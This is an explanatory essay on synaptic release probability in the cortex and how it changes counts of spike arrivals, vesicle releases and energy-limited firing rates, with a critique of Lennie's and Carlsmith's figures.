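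At a calcium concentration of 1.5 millimolar, Molnár and colleagues measured v, the probability that a release site releases a vesicle when a spike arrives, at 0.33 in human connections and 0.17 in rat ones. A human contact has 6.2 release sites, so it releases about 2.0 vesicles per arrival, and P, its probability of releasing at least one, is about 0.92. A rat contact has 1.6 sites, so it releases about 0.27 vesicles per arrival and has a P of about 0.26. Counting released vesicles instead of spike arrivals therefore doubles the count at the human contacts and cuts it by nearly three quarters at the rat contacts.

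These measurements show that a count of releases need not be smaller than a count of spike arrivals. They do not justify doubling a whole-brain tally, however, because they cover only one kind of connection, and the cortex contains far more pyramidal cells than interneurons.

Whether a second vesicle counts as a second operation depends on what an operation represents. Carlsmith's one FLOP represents a single addition, which a computer performs once whether the contact releases one vesicle or three. For this purpose, the right count is the number of spike arrivals that release at least one vesicle, which depends on P. Estimating how much transmitter the brain uses requires m instead.

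Two vesicles may also have less than twice the effect of one. If the first vesicle's transmitter occupies most of the receptors opposite it, a second vesicle released onto the same receptors has few left to open. Molnár and colleagues added a drug to prevent this saturation, so that the currents they measured would reflect the number of vesicles. In a brain without the drug, each extra vesicle might add less current.

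### Mistaking a connection's failures for a contact's

The most common mistake in converting between these units is to use a connection's failure rate for each contact. Suppose a connection with five contacts fails on 20% of spikes. If the contacts fail independently, P at each contact must be below 0.8, because a 20% failure rate at each would make all five fail together on only 0.03% of spikes.

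The correct calculation runs the failure formula backwards. If F is the connection failure rate and the k contacts are alike and independent, then

P = 1 − F^(1/k)

If a connection with five identical, independent contacts fails on 20% of spikes, each contact fails on 72% of them (the fifth root of 0.2 is 0.72), so the release probability per contact, P, is about 0.28. With one release site per contact, a spike releases 1.4 vesicles on average across the connection. Mistakenly using the connection's 0.8 as P would give 4 vesicles, nearly three times the correct number.

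A 20% failure rate implies a P of 0.42 for a connection with three contacts and 0.18 for one with eight. A published failure rate is therefore of little use for a tally without k, the number of contacts.

Contacts rarely all have the same P, so the formula's estimate of the average is usually a little too high. Suppose one of the five contacts has a P of 0.7 and the other four about 0.1 each. The connection still fails on 20% of spikes, but the average P is only 0.22. The formula gives the true average only if all five are equal, and otherwise it gives an upper limit.

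Contacts could also fail together, for example if a spike died out in the axon before reaching any of them. This would make the contacts look less reliable than they are, but it seems to be uncommon. Hardingham and colleagues found far more failures than their model predicted in only three of 180 recordings, and they could explain those three by assuming that 8 to 31% of spikes never reached the contacts.

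A well-known estimate of the brain's energy use mistakenly relies on failure rates for whole connections to support an assumption about individual contacts. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) assumes a 50% failure rate at each of the 17,500 contacts that an average human cortical neuron makes. In his supplement, he calls this figure conservative on the grounds that failure rates in the cortex are below 20% near body temperature and when spikes are infrequent, citing Markram and colleagues (1997) and Hardingham and Larkman (1998). Both papers report recordings from pairs of connected cells, so their failure rates apply to whole connections.

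Converting failure rates per connection into failure rates per contact changes the argument. If a layer 5 connection with four to eight contacts failed 20% of the time, Lennie's upper limit, each contact would fail on 67 to 82% of arriving spikes. Hardingham and colleagues later measured a lower average failure rate for layer 5 connections, 12%, which still implies that each contact fails on 59 to 77% of arriving spikes. For connections in layers 2 and 3, which have about 2.6 contacts, a 20% connection failure rate implies that each contact fails on 54% of arriving spikes.

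A 50% failure rate is a reasonable guess for a contact, but it isn't conservative, and the evidence Lennie cites suggests it may be too low. This hardly affects his own conclusion, because raising the failure rate from 20% to 80% only doubles his estimate of the firing rate the cortex can sustain. But the same change would cut a count of releases to a quarter, assuming one release site per contact.

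### Release probability and the number of sites

Connections with more release sites tend to have a lower release probability at each site. Hardingham and colleagues found this in their 50 fitted connections, where the number of sites accounted for about 36% of the variation in release probability. A 2012 review by Harris, Jolivet and Attwell, quoted in BioNumbers' *Probability of release of vesicle at synapse*, draws on these results and similar ones from the hippocampus. It puts the average probability per site at about 0.7 for connections with one site, 0.25 to 0.4 for those with four, and 0.1 for those with about ten.

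Multiplying each probability by the number of sites gives a surprisingly similar number of vesicles per spike across connections. On average, a one-site connection releases 0.7, a four-site connection 1.0 to 1.6, and a ten-site connection about 1. Their failure rates are also similar, at 30%, 13 to 32%, and 35% respectively. If this held throughout the brain, a spike would release about one vesicle per connection, regardless of the number of contacts. The number of releases would then be close to the number of connection events, and a tally would not need separate values for k and P.

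It also means that a P measured at single-site connections will be too high for most other connections. Applying 0.7 to each contact in a ten-contact connection would give seven releases for every one that occurred.

Some of this pattern may come from the way researchers estimate the number of sites and the release probability. They usually infer both from the same recordings, and an estimate with too many sites will have too low a probability at each. *Structural Properties of Synaptic Transmission and Temporal Dynamics*, a study of layer 5 connections in adult rats, gives a release probability that depends on the assumed number of contacts. The study calculates it from the variation in the responses, assuming four contacts per connection, a number that comes from tracing the cells.

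Suppose that every vesicle has the same effect and that the standard deviation of the responses is 30% of their average. In the binomial model, the square of that ratio equals (1 − v)/(Nv), where N is the number of sites in the whole connection. The same recording then gives a v of 0.74 if there are four sites, but 0.48 if there are twelve, or three per contact. The estimated number of vesicles per spike also changes, from 2.9 to 5.8. Hardingham and colleagues fitted the number of sites instead of assuming it, but they too warn that their data determine the average number of vesicles released better than either the number of sites or the release probability.

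The pattern is also not universal. In the layer 5 connections that Loebel and colleagues studied, stronger connections had more release sites but no lower release probability. At the average probability of 0.46, a connection with 53 sites would release about 24 vesicles per spike. Their estimate of sites may well be too high, but the human connections onto interneurons also depart from the one-vesicle rule, releasing nearly seven vesicles per spike with 20.5 sites and a v of 0.33.

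## Finding a value for release probability

Published values for P, the release probability of a contact, range from Körber and Kuner's 0.15 to about 0.5, even for ordinary contacts in the forebrain. Some of the gap arises because some methods measure v, others P, and others the failure rate of a whole connection. Nearly all the measurements also come from brain slices kept alive in a dish, where contacts may release more readily than in an animal.

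### Counting failures

The simplest method is to stimulate one axon many times and count how often the receiving cell doesn't respond. In a technique called minimal stimulation, a researcher places an electrode among the axons in a brain slice and turns the current down until it seems to excite only one of them. Because that axon may make several contacts onto the recorded cell, this method measures the failure rate of the whole connection rather than P.

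A stimulus that weak sometimes fails to excite the axon, and the researcher then mistakes the missing response for a synaptic failure. To prevent this, *Optical Quantal Analysis Using Ca2+ Indicators* (Padamsey, Tong and Emptage, 2019) recommends turning the stimulus down until the responses stop and then setting it at least 20% above that threshold.

Some contacts also release transmitter without producing a visible response. These silent contacts lack AMPA receptors, the channels that carry most of the fast current at excitatory synapses. They have only NMDA receptors, which magnesium ions block at the cell's usual voltage. Yang, Wong and colleagues (*Distinct transmission sites within a synapse for strengthening and homeostasis*, 2025) counted failures at two voltages in slices of mouse visual cortex. At −60 millivolts only AMPA receptors respond, and at +40 millivolts both kinds do. From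 the difference, they calculated that about half the contacts were silent in mice aged 10 to 14 days, and fewer than a fifth in mice aged 30 days.

Suppose a connection has four contacts with a P of 0.4, and two of them are silent. All four fail to release on 13% of spikes. A researcher recording at −60 millivolts sees no response on 36% of spikes, because only two contacts can produce one. Calculating P from that 36% as if all four contacts could produce a response gives 0.23, little more than half the true value. Failure counts from very young animals are therefore likely to make contacts look less reliable than they are.

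### Recording from connected pairs

In a paired recording, the researcher makes one neuron fire and records from another, which leaves little doubt about which axon carried the spike. The recording also gives a connection failure rate. Hunt, Leibner and colleagues (2022), in *Strong and reliable synaptic communication between pyramidal neurons in adult human cerebral cortex*, recorded from pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 of the temporal cortex. They reported failure rates of 0% in human tissue and 25% in mouse tissue, and the human connections were about three times as strong as the mouse connections.

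The method works well for strong connections like these, but in weaker ones a small response can disappear in the electrical noise and look like a failure. In *Sparse recurrent excitatory connectivity in the microcircuit of the adult mouse and human cortex*, Seeman, Campagnola and colleagues (2018) recorded from up to eight neurons at once. Most of their mouse connections produced average responses below 0.5 millivolts. For the large majority of connections, they could not tell a spike that released nothing from one whose response was too small to detect, so they used the variability of the responses as a rough guide to release probability.

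Overlooking small responses makes the measured failure rate too high. But de Kock and Feldmeyer (2023) point out in *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission* that researchers also overlook whole connections whose average response is too weak to notice. Weak connections tend to fail more often, so leaving them out makes the measured average failure rate too low. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

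Even an accurate failure rate can mislead, because a connection with many release sites rarely fails whatever its release probability. Bornschein, Schwarze and colleagues (2026), in *Loose coupling between Ca2+ channels and release sensors as a synaptic correlate of higher-order brain function*, compared connections between layer 5 pyramidal cells in the prefrontal and somatosensory cortex of mice. The median connection failed on 16% of spikes in the prefrontal cortex and on none in the somatosensory cortex. Yet the release probability v was similar, at 0.50 and 0.66, and the difference was not statistically significant. The somatosensory connections had about eight release sites, compared with two in the prefrontal cortex.

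### Fitting the quantal model

Those values of v come from the method Molnár and colleagues used on human tissue, which fits a curve to the variance of the responses as calcium in the bath changes. We can check the fitted values against the recorded failure rates. With v at 0.50 and 2.1 sites, the model predicts that a prefrontal connection fails on about 25% of spikes, somewhat more than the 16% recorded. For the touch area it predicts 0.01%, and the recorded median was zero. A referee for the journal *eLife* noted that the group used only three calcium concentrations, which limits the precision of the fit.

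Another way to estimate v, which Loebel and colleagues also used, is to measure how fast responses shrink during a rapid train of spikes. Testa-Silva, Verhoog and colleagues (2014) did this in *High Bandwidth Synaptic Communication and Frequency Tracking in Human Neocortex* for 27 human and 46 mouse connections between pyramidal cells, the human ones all from layers 2 and 3. They estimated U, the share of available vesicles that each spike uses, at 0.45 in humans, 0.25 in young mice and 0.29 in adult mice. U equals v when a connection is rested and its release sites are all full.

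This works only if the responses shrink because vesicles run out, which not everyone accepts. Shin and colleagues studied connections in layers 2 and 3 of the rat prefrontal cortex in *Progressive overfilling of readily releasable pool underlies short-term facilitation at recurrent excitatory synapses*. At these connections, the response to a second spike 20 milliseconds after the first is more than 80% smaller. They conclude that a spike releases almost every vesicle that is fully ready, and that v is well below 1 only because many sites have no such vesicle.

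If ready vesicles at these connections already have a high chance of release, extra calcium should barely strengthen the connections. Raising the calcium concentration in the bath from 1.3 to 2.5 millimolar should have tripled the response if release had much room to increase. The response grew by 23%, which was not statistically significant. But there were only eight recordings, and a referee calculated that the result was compatible with anything from a 4% fall to a 60% rise. In two of the recordings the response nearly doubled, and the referee inferred that a ready vesicle there had less than a 20% chance of release.

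The referee also cites a 1997 study of the hippocampus by Dobrunz and Stevens, in which the second response shrank whether or not the first spike had released transmitter. If the same happens in the cortex, fitting v as if used-up vesicles caused all the shrinkage will overestimate it.

### Imaging single contacts

Researchers can measure P directly at a single contact with a microscope. Padamsey and colleagues fill the receiving cell with a dye that brightens when it binds calcium. Most excitatory contacts sit on small bumps called spines, and when a contact releases transmitter, calcium enters the spine and the dye lights up. P is the share of spikes that light up the spine.

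The light gradually damages the cell, so the group typically uses only 20 to 30 trials per contact. The standard error of the estimated release probability P is √(P(1 − P)/N), where N is the number of trials. With a P of 0.5 and 30 trials, the standard error is 0.09, so the true value could easily be 0.35 or 0.65 when the measured value is 0.5. The error matters less when a researcher averages over many contacts.

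A more serious problem is that researchers search for a spine that lights up, so they tend to find reliable contacts first. To reduce this bias, Padamsey and colleagues search with two pulses 70 milliseconds apart, because an unreliable contact is more likely to respond to the second. Electrode position also matters, because an electrode less than 5 micrometres from the contact can excite it directly and let in extra calcium. According to Padamsey and colleagues, a study with electrodes that close found an average P of 0.80, while studies with more distant electrodes found about 0.2 to 0.4.

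Newer experiments detect the transmitter itself. *Vesicular release probability sets the strength of individual Schaffer collateral synapses* describes one in cultured slices of rat hippocampus. The researchers gave neurons iGluSnFR, a protein that brightens when it binds glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter. They then triggered single spikes and watched the boutons, the swellings where an axon contacts other cells. This method detects release even at silent contacts, because it doesn't depend on the receiving cell's receptors. The flash is faint and brief, so they scanned each bouton every two milliseconds to avoid missing its peak and wrongly counting the spike as a failure to release.

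In *Incomplete synaptic vesicle priming functionally disconnects CA1 pyramidal cells*, Holderith and Nusser (2026) used glutamate imaging to study the local boutons of pyramidal cells in CA1, a region of the hippocampus. About a quarter contacted the spines of other CA1 pyramidal cells, and these released glutamate very rarely or never. More calcium, or a drug that promotes vesicle priming, made them work normally.

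Contacts that release nothing look like synapses in an electron microscope, so a whole-brain count would include them. If a quarter of contacts released nothing and the rest had an average release probability of 0.3, the average over all counted contacts would be 0.23. A study that imaged only responsive contacts would report 0.3.

P also depends on the type of receiving neuron. Koester and Johnston (2005) found this in *Target Cell-Dependent Normalization of Transmitter Release at Neocortical Synapses* by measuring release at single contacts between neurons in layers 2 and 3 of rat cortex. A value for contacts between pyramidal cells therefore may not apply to their contacts with interneurons.

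### From slices to living brains

Borst (2010), in *The low synaptic release probability in vivo*, reviewed measurements from slices and cultured neurons and put the average P in those preparations as high as 0.5. He argued that P is much lower in the living brain, because responses there depend relatively little on how recently the synapse was active. If each contact has one release site, which has no time to refill between two spikes, the first spike empties a fraction P of the sites and the second response shrinks by the same fraction. The second response is 50% smaller than the first when P is 0.5, but only 10% smaller when P is 0.1.

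The inference isn't watertight. Calcium left over from the first spike can make the remaining vesicles more likely to fuse, which hides the effect of the empty sites. Constant background activity, which Borst lists among the possible reasons for the difference, may also have emptied some of the sites before the experiment begins. In that case a contact would have a low P in the animal and a high one after resting in a slice. For a tally, the value in the animal is the one that matters. (Körber and Kuner cite Borst's review for their figure of 15%, so the two are not independent evidence.)

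Borst also suggests that the brain's own fluid contains less calcium than the bath around a slice. According to de Kock and Feldmeyer, most studies of cortical connections use 2 millimolar, while the concentration in human cerebrospinal fluid can be as low as 1.2. The effect on release can be large. *Layer Specific Development of Neocortical Pyramidal to Fast Spiking Cell Synapses* reports measurements in rat cortex at connections from layer 5 pyramidal cells to interneurons. Release there followed the curve

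release, as a share of its maximum = c⁴ / (c⁴ + K⁴)

where c is the calcium concentration and K is 2.29 millimolar in four-week-old rats. At 2 millimolar, release is 37% of its maximum. At 1.2 millimolar it is 7%, about a fifth as much.

Other synapses are less sensitive to calcium. The referee of Shin's paper says that raising calcium from 1.2 to 2 millimolar strengthens a well-studied hippocampal synapse about 2.5-fold. Shin and colleagues found little effect in the prefrontal cortex. A slice value of 0.5 might therefore correspond to roughly 0.1, 0.2 or nearly 0.5 in the living brain, depending on the synapse.

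Temperature and the animal's age also affect release, though age doesn't always matter. The rat connections onto interneurons responded to calcium similarly at two and four weeks. Release also depends on chemicals such as acetylcholine and serotonin, which are present in a living brain but largely absent from a bath. Some raise release probability and others lower it.

Work from Leipzig University might seem to contradict Borst. In *The intracellular Ca2+ sensitivity of transmitter release in glutamatergic neocortical boutons*, Bornschein, Brachtendorf and colleagues (2025) used laser flashes to free calcium inside contacts made by layer 5 pyramidal cells in mice, then measured the transmitter release that followed. These contacts rely on synaptotagmin 1, a calcium sensor that triggers release at much lower calcium concentrations than synaptotagmin 2, the sensor at the synapses towards the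 back of the brain used for comparison. Leipzig University's *Synapses in the cerebral cortex are more reliable* therefore describes cortical transmission as very reliable even at low calcium.

"Low calcium" here means the concentration inside the contact, not in the fluid around it. In the Leipzig group's later recordings, a spike raised the average concentration inside a contact in the touch area by about 240 nanomolar, several thousand times less than the concentration outside. The group's v of 0.66 for these synapses comes from slices in 2 millimolar calcium. A sensitive sensor helps a contact release transmitter when little calcium enters, but less calcium enters when there is less outside, so the 2025 result is compatible with a lower P in the living brain.

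Recordings from living animals mostly support Borst, although none measures P cleanly. Sedigh-Sarvestani, Palmer and Contreras (2019), in *Thalamocortical synapses in the cat visual system in vivo are weak and unreliable*, recorded from 36 pairs of connected neurons in living cats, each pair with one neuron in the thalamus and one in the visual cortex. On average, 37% of the thalamic neuron's spikes produced no detectable response in the cortical neuron (range 7% to 56%). The responses also varied nearly ten times as much from spike to spike as earlier researchers had found in slices of the same pathway.

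The 37% may include cases where a vesicle fused but an inhibitory input cancelled its effect, or where the response was too small to detect at the cell body, so it is not a release failure rate. Treating it as a connection failure rate would give a P of 0.28 for a connection with three contacts and 0.18 for one with five. P would be higher if a vesicle did fuse in some of the cases counted as failures.

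*Single synaptic inputs drive high-precision action potentials in parvalbumin expressing GABA-ergic cortical neurons in vivo* reports higher failure rates in the living mouse cortex than in slices. Even so, one spike from a pyramidal cell sometimes made a neighbouring inhibitory neuron fire. Many such experiments can't provide a failure rate. *Multiple Two-Photon Targeted Whole-Cell Patch-Clamp Recordings From Monosynaptically Connected Neurons in vivo*, for example, describes triggering a spike every second or two and averaging the responses, which gives the strength of a connection but not how often it fails.

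The best experiment would record a neuron's spikes in a living animal while imaging release at its individual contacts. *Glutamate indicators with increased sensitivity and tailored deactivation rates* reports such an experiment in mouse visual cortex, using iGluSnFR4, a glutamate sensor that detects release after a single spike better than the previous version. But the researchers were testing the sensor, and they averaged the light over many spikes. Two contacts would give the same average if one released half as often as the other but produced twice as much light each time. To measure P, the researchers would have to classify each spike by whether it triggered release at the contact.

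### What human recordings can tell us

Hunt and colleagues' failure rate of 0% does not establish that P is 1 in human cortex, because no experiment can show that a connection never fails. A connection that succeeds 30 times out of 30 could still have a true failure rate of nearly 10%, since a connection that unreliable would succeed 30 times in a row about one time in 20. With four contacts, a 10% connection failure rate requires a P of only 0.44. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, some connections with three to five contacts showed no failures even with a P of about 0.5.

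The chance of release at each site can be even lower if contacts between human pyramidal cells have several release sites each, as contacts onto human interneurons do. With six sites and a v of 0.3, a contact releases transmitter on 88% of spikes, and a connection with three such contacts releases none on about one spike in 600.

The mouse result is more informative. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that both human and rodent connections in these layers have about two to four contacts, so a 25% connection failure rate implies a P of 0.50 with two contacts, 0.37 with three and 0.29 with four. Human contacts of this type are probably more reliable than mouse ones. Testa-Silva's higher U supports this, and de Kock and Feldmeyer note that two independent laboratories found human connections in these layers to be stronger.

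Applying these results to the whole brain would be a mistake, though. Eichler, Kruse and colleagues (2025) explain in *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* that living human tissue comes from operations for epilepsy or tumours. The patients differ in age and medical history, and transport times vary. Researchers use tissue from outside the diseased area where they can. Seeman and colleagues found no significant difference between epilepsy and tumour patients in how often neurons connected, which is somewhat reassuring, but they had no healthy people for comparison.

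Most of the tissue comes from the temporal and frontal cortex, and most recordings from its upper layers. Seeman's group found 59 human connections in layers 2 and 3, but only 13 in layer 5, four in layer 4 and one in layer 6. Cutting a slice also severs most long-range axons, so paired recordings cover connections between near neighbours. They provide almost no data on inputs from the thalamus or distant parts of the cortex, and none on the cerebellum. The human data show that some local connections transmit something on almost every isolated spike, but they don't provide an average P for the brain.

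### Averaging over spikes

Measured values of P usually apply to an isolated spike, because researchers let the synapse rest before testing it. Seeman and colleagues, for example, left 15 seconds between trials. In a brain, spikes often come in quick succession, and P changes from one to the next as release sites empty and refill and as calcium builds up and clears.

In Testa-Silva's experiment, eight spikes at 30 per second reduced the response to 38% of its initial size in human connections and 30% in adult mouse connections. Half a second later, the human connections had recovered completely, while the mouse connections had recovered to 72%. Other connections become more reliable after a first spike. In Bornschein's recordings from the mouse prefrontal cortex, the typical success rate rose from 81% on the first spike to 91% on a second one 20 milliseconds later. In the touch area, the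 success rate stayed near 100% although the second response was about a fifth smaller. A connection with several release sites can release fewer vesicles without failing more often.

The model that Testa-Silva and colleagues fitted shows how much the firing rate matters. Let R be the share of the vesicle supply available when a spike arrives. The spike uses a share U of it, and the supply then recovers with a time constant τ. For evenly spaced spikes with a gap of T between them, R settles at

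R = (1 − e^(−T/τ)) / (1 − (1 − U)e^(−T/τ))

and each spike releases a share U × R of the full supply. With the human values, a U of 0.45 and a τ of 144 milliseconds, that share is 0.45 at one spike per second, 0.31 at 10 and 0.17 at 30. With the adult mouse values, 0.29 and 483 milliseconds, it falls from 0.28 to 0.13 and then to 0.06.

An average P for a tally should therefore be an average over spikes, not over contacts. A contact that receives 20 times as many spikes should count 20 times as much:

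average P = (sum of rate × P over all contacts) / (sum of rates over all contacts)

Suppose half the contacts receive 0.1 spikes per second and have a P of 0.5, while the other half receive 1.9 and have a P of 0.1. The quiet contacts each produce 0.05 successes per second and the busy ones 0.19, so the true mean is 0.12. Multiplying the mean rate of 1 spike per second by the mean P of 0.3 gives 0.30, which overstates the total by a factor of 2.5.

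If the busy contacts were instead the reliable ones, the true mean would be 0.48 and the shortcut would give too low a value. Vesicle depletion tends to lower P at busy contacts, and facilitation tends to raise it. It is unknown which effect is stronger across the whole brain.

The same weighting applies to a single contact whose P changes over time. If P is 0.4 for the one spike in five that follows a rest and 0.15 for the other four, which arrive late in a burst, the contact releases transmitter on 20% of spikes. A slice experiment that tested it only after rests would give 40%.

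### A range for the tally

| Preparation and species | What the number measures | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slices and cultures, review average | P | as high as 0.5 | Borst |
| Typical forebrain synapse | P | about 0.15 | Körber and Kuner |
| Hippocampal slices, single contacts | P | about 0.2 to 0.4; 0.80 with the electrode very close | Padamsey and colleagues |
| Mouse slices, layer 5, touch area | v; connection failure | 0.66; 0% | Bornschein and colleagues (2026) |
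| Mouse slices, layer 5, prefrontal cortex | v; connection failure | 0.50; 16% | Bornschein and colleagues (2026) |
| Mouse slices, layers 2 and 3 | connection failure | 25%, or a P of 0.29 to 0.50 with two to four contacts | Hunt and colleagues |
| Human slices, layers 2 and 3 | connection failure | 0%, which doesn't determine P | Hunt and colleagues |
| Human and mouse slices, trains of spikes | U, close to v in a rested connection | 0.45 in humans; 0.25 to 0.29 in mice | Testa-Silva and colleagues |
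| Human slices, pyramidal cell to interneuron | v | 0.33 | Molnár and colleagues |
| Living cats, thalamus to cortex | spikes with no detectable response | 37% | Sedigh-Sarvestani and colleagues |

For the whole human brain, a defensible range for the spike-weighted average of P is 0.1 to 0.5, with 0.2 as a working value. The top of the range is the slice average, uncorrected for the reduction expected in a living brain. Human contacts may be more reliable than rodent ones, which would offset some of that reduction. Dividing 0.5 by the 2.5-fold effect of calcium at the hippocampal synapse gives the working value, and dividing it by the fivefold effect at the rat connections onto interneurons gives the bottom of the range.

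The average could be below 0.1 if many contacts are nearly silent, or if most spikes arrive in bursts at contacts that have run low on vesicles. It could exceed 0.5 if most of the brain's contacts resembled the human contacts onto interneurons, which release transmitter on about nine spikes in ten.

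## Multiplying out the totals for the human brain

Carlsmith estimates 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spike arrivals per second. If each successful arrival releases exactly one vesicle, a release probability (P) of 0.1 to 0.5 gives 10¹² to 5 × 10¹⁴ releases per second. At the working value of 0.2, the range is 2 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁴.

The table below converts 10¹⁴ arrivals per second, the middle of Carlsmith's range on a logarithmic scale, into the other units. It assumes 4.6 contacts per connection, as in the model of rat cortex.

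| Event counted, per second | P = 0.1 | P = 0.2 | P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike arrivals at contacts | 10 × 10¹³ | 10 × 10¹³ | 10 × 10¹³ |
| Arrivals that release at least one vesicle | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 5.0 × 10¹³ |
| Vesicles released, if contacts have very many sites | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 2.2 × 10¹³ | 6.9 × 10¹³ |
| Spikes crossing a connection | 2.2 × 10¹³ | 2.2 × 10¹³ | 2.2 × 10¹³ |
| Spikes crossing a connection that release something | 0.8 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 2.1 × 10¹³ |

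The vesicle row is an upper limit for contacts that all have the same P. As the number of sites grows and P stays fixed, the mean number of vesicles per arrival approaches −ln(1 − P), which is 0.22 when P is 0.2. Assuming one vesicle per success therefore makes little difference at low P. The assumption would matter more if a minority of very reliable contacts, like the human contacts onto interneurons, produced most of the brain's releases.

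This arithmetic treats the firing rate and the release probability as independent estimates, which is fine if the rate comes from recordings of spikes. But Carlsmith gives most weight to estimates based on energy use, and calculating a firing rate from energy use requires assuming a release probability.

### From glucose to a firing rate

The energy estimate comes from Lennie, who asked how many spikes the human cortex has enough energy to produce. He started with brain scans, which show that a gram of cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per minute. Each glucose molecule yields about 30 molecules of ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells. A cortex of 475 grams therefore uses 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules per minute.

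About half of this, 1.7 × 10²¹, goes to the sodium-potassium pump, a protein that moves ions back across the cell membrane after they have leaked or flowed through it. Blocking the pump with a drug cuts energy use by about 50%. The pump works even when no neuron fires, because every cell maintains a resting voltage. Lennie estimated that maintaining this voltage uses 1.3 × 10²¹ ATP per minute for neurons and their supporting cells together. The remainder, about 3.9 × 10²⁰, is available for spikes. Dividing the unrounded remainder among 19 billion cortical neurons gives about 3.5 × 10⁸ ATP per neuron per second.

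Next, he estimated that one spike uses 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP molecules. Synaptic currents in the receiving cells account for 52% of this and conducting the spike along the axon for 33%. Dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives its inputs, use another 6%. Releasing and recycling transmitter uses most of the rest.

The pump uses 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP per spike, which is everything except the ATP used for release and recycling. Dividing 3.5 × 10⁸ by 2.2 × 10⁹ gives 0.16 spikes per second. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) calls the switch from 2.4 to 2.2 an apparent error, but it looks deliberate, since the energy being divided is only the pump's.

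### Why the firing rate depends on release probability

Synaptic currents flow only after a release, so their cost depends on P. At Lennie's assumed failure rate of 50%, the currents cost 1.2 × 10⁹ ATP per spike. If every contact succeeded they would cost 2.4 × 10⁹. The remaining 1.0 × 10⁹ goes to the axon, dendrites and cell body, and the neuron uses it on every spike whatever the contacts do. That gives an approximate formula for the firing rate that the budget can support:

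rate = 3.5 × 10⁸ / (1.0 × 10⁹ + 2.4 × 10⁹ × P)

We can check the formula against Lennie's supplement, which gives firing rates for two other failure rates. The formula gives 0.12 spikes per second at 20% failure, 0.16 at 50% and 0.24 at 80%, matching his results.

His figures also imply 3.3 × 10¹⁴ contacts in the neocortex (the layered outer part that makes up nearly all of the human cortex). Multiplying by the rates gives these totals, with a last row from the formula alone:

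| P | Spikes per second | Arrivals per second in the cortex | Releases per second in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 4.0 × 10¹³ | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 5.3 × 10¹³ | 2.7 × 10¹³ |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 8.0 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 9.4 × 10¹³ | 0.9 × 10¹³ |

When P falls from 0.8 to 0.2, arrivals double and releases halve. Each spike uses less energy when contacts are less reliable, so the same energy supports more spikes, which make up for some of the lost releases.

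Using Lennie's 0.16 with a P of 0.2 would give 1.1 × 10¹³ releases per second, which is a third too low. With a P of 0.1, the result would be a little over half the right number. These errors are small compared with the hundredfold range of the standard tally, but they are easy to avoid.

The same problem affects the top of the simple range. Carlsmith's upper rate of 1 spike per second rests partly on a second figure of Lennie's, 0.94. Lennie got this figure by choosing several inputs that all raise the spike rate the energy supply can support. He raised glucose use to 0.50 micromoles and the pump's share of the energy to 60%. He assumed that myelin, a sheath that reduces the energy used in conduction, covers a quarter of the axons. He made axons and dendrites 25% thicker, which at constant volume means they are shorter and have less membrane to recharge. He also lowered the reliability of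 synapses to 0.25.

Recalculating the budget with those inputs reproduces the rate of 0.94 spikes per second. Returning P to 0.5 while keeping the other generous inputs lowers the rate to 0.65. Multiplying roughly 1 spike per second by a P of 0.5 is therefore inconsistent, because the higher rate depends on a lower P. For 10¹⁵ contacts, the consistent figure is about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ releases per second instead of 5 × 10¹⁴.

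Even 5 × 10¹⁴ releases per second may be too many. Lennie estimates that the receiving cell uses about 1.4 × 10⁵ ATP molecules per release, and that the cortex accounts for 44% of the brain's energy use. By those figures, synaptic currents alone would take a little over half of the whole brain's energy.

### Synapse number and firing rate are linked too

The number of contacts affects the energy a spike uses in the same way as their reliability does. According to Open Philanthropy's endnotes to the Carlsmith report, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that the energy budget might rule out having both 10,000 synapses per neuron and a high firing rate. Carlsmith did not investigate this, but Lennie's figures allow a rough test.

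Estimates of contacts per cortical neuron vary a good deal. The endnotes quote a 2003 paper by Pakkenberg and colleagues that gives about 7,000, well under half of Lennie's 17,500. *Unsupervised sleep-like plasticity*, as one might shorten the title of *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026), uses at least 30,000 for pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 of the human cortex. With P at 0.2 and 19 billion neurons, the budget gives:

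| Contacts per neuron | Spikes per second | Arrivals per second | Releases per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 0.29 | 3.9 × 10¹³ | 0.8 × 10¹³ |
| 17,500 | 0.24 | 8.0 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| 30,000 | 0.19 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2.2 × 10¹³ |

Raising the number of contacts from 7,000 to 30,000, more than a fourfold increase, raises arrivals and releases less than threefold. The true increase is probably smaller still, because a neuron with more contacts presumably needs a longer axon, and the table keeps the axon's energy use fixed. So Shulman's point holds, but only mildly at these rates. It is stronger when P is high, because each extra contact then uses more energy per spike.

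The energy supply also limits the rate of releases. Lennie's central energy budget would support about 4.9 × 10¹³ releases per second in the cortex if conducting spikes used no energy and all the available ATP went to synaptic currents. Exceeding this rate would require a larger energy supply or less energy per release, whatever the synapse number, firing rate or P.

### The weakest part of the budget

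Lennie concludes that no single source of uncertainty has a large effect on the firing rate. His own supplement suggests otherwise for at least one of them:

| Change to one input | Spikes per second |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| Pump uses 40% of the energy instead of 50% | 0.02 |
| Pump uses 60% | 0.30 |
| Glucose use of 0.60 instead of 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Axons and dendrites 25% thicker | 0.26 |
| Half as many neurons | 0.23 |
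| Failure rate of 80% | 0.24 |
| Failure rate of 20% | 0.12 |
| Myelin on every axon within the cortex | 0.18 |

Changing the pump's share between 40% and 60%, both of which come from published estimates, changes the rate fifteenfold. The rate is this sensitive because the energy for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers, 1.7 and 1.3 × 10²¹ ATP per minute. If the pump used 20% less energy, nearly all of that difference would disappear. Release probability matters much less because it affects how the cortex uses the energy for spikes, not how much there is.

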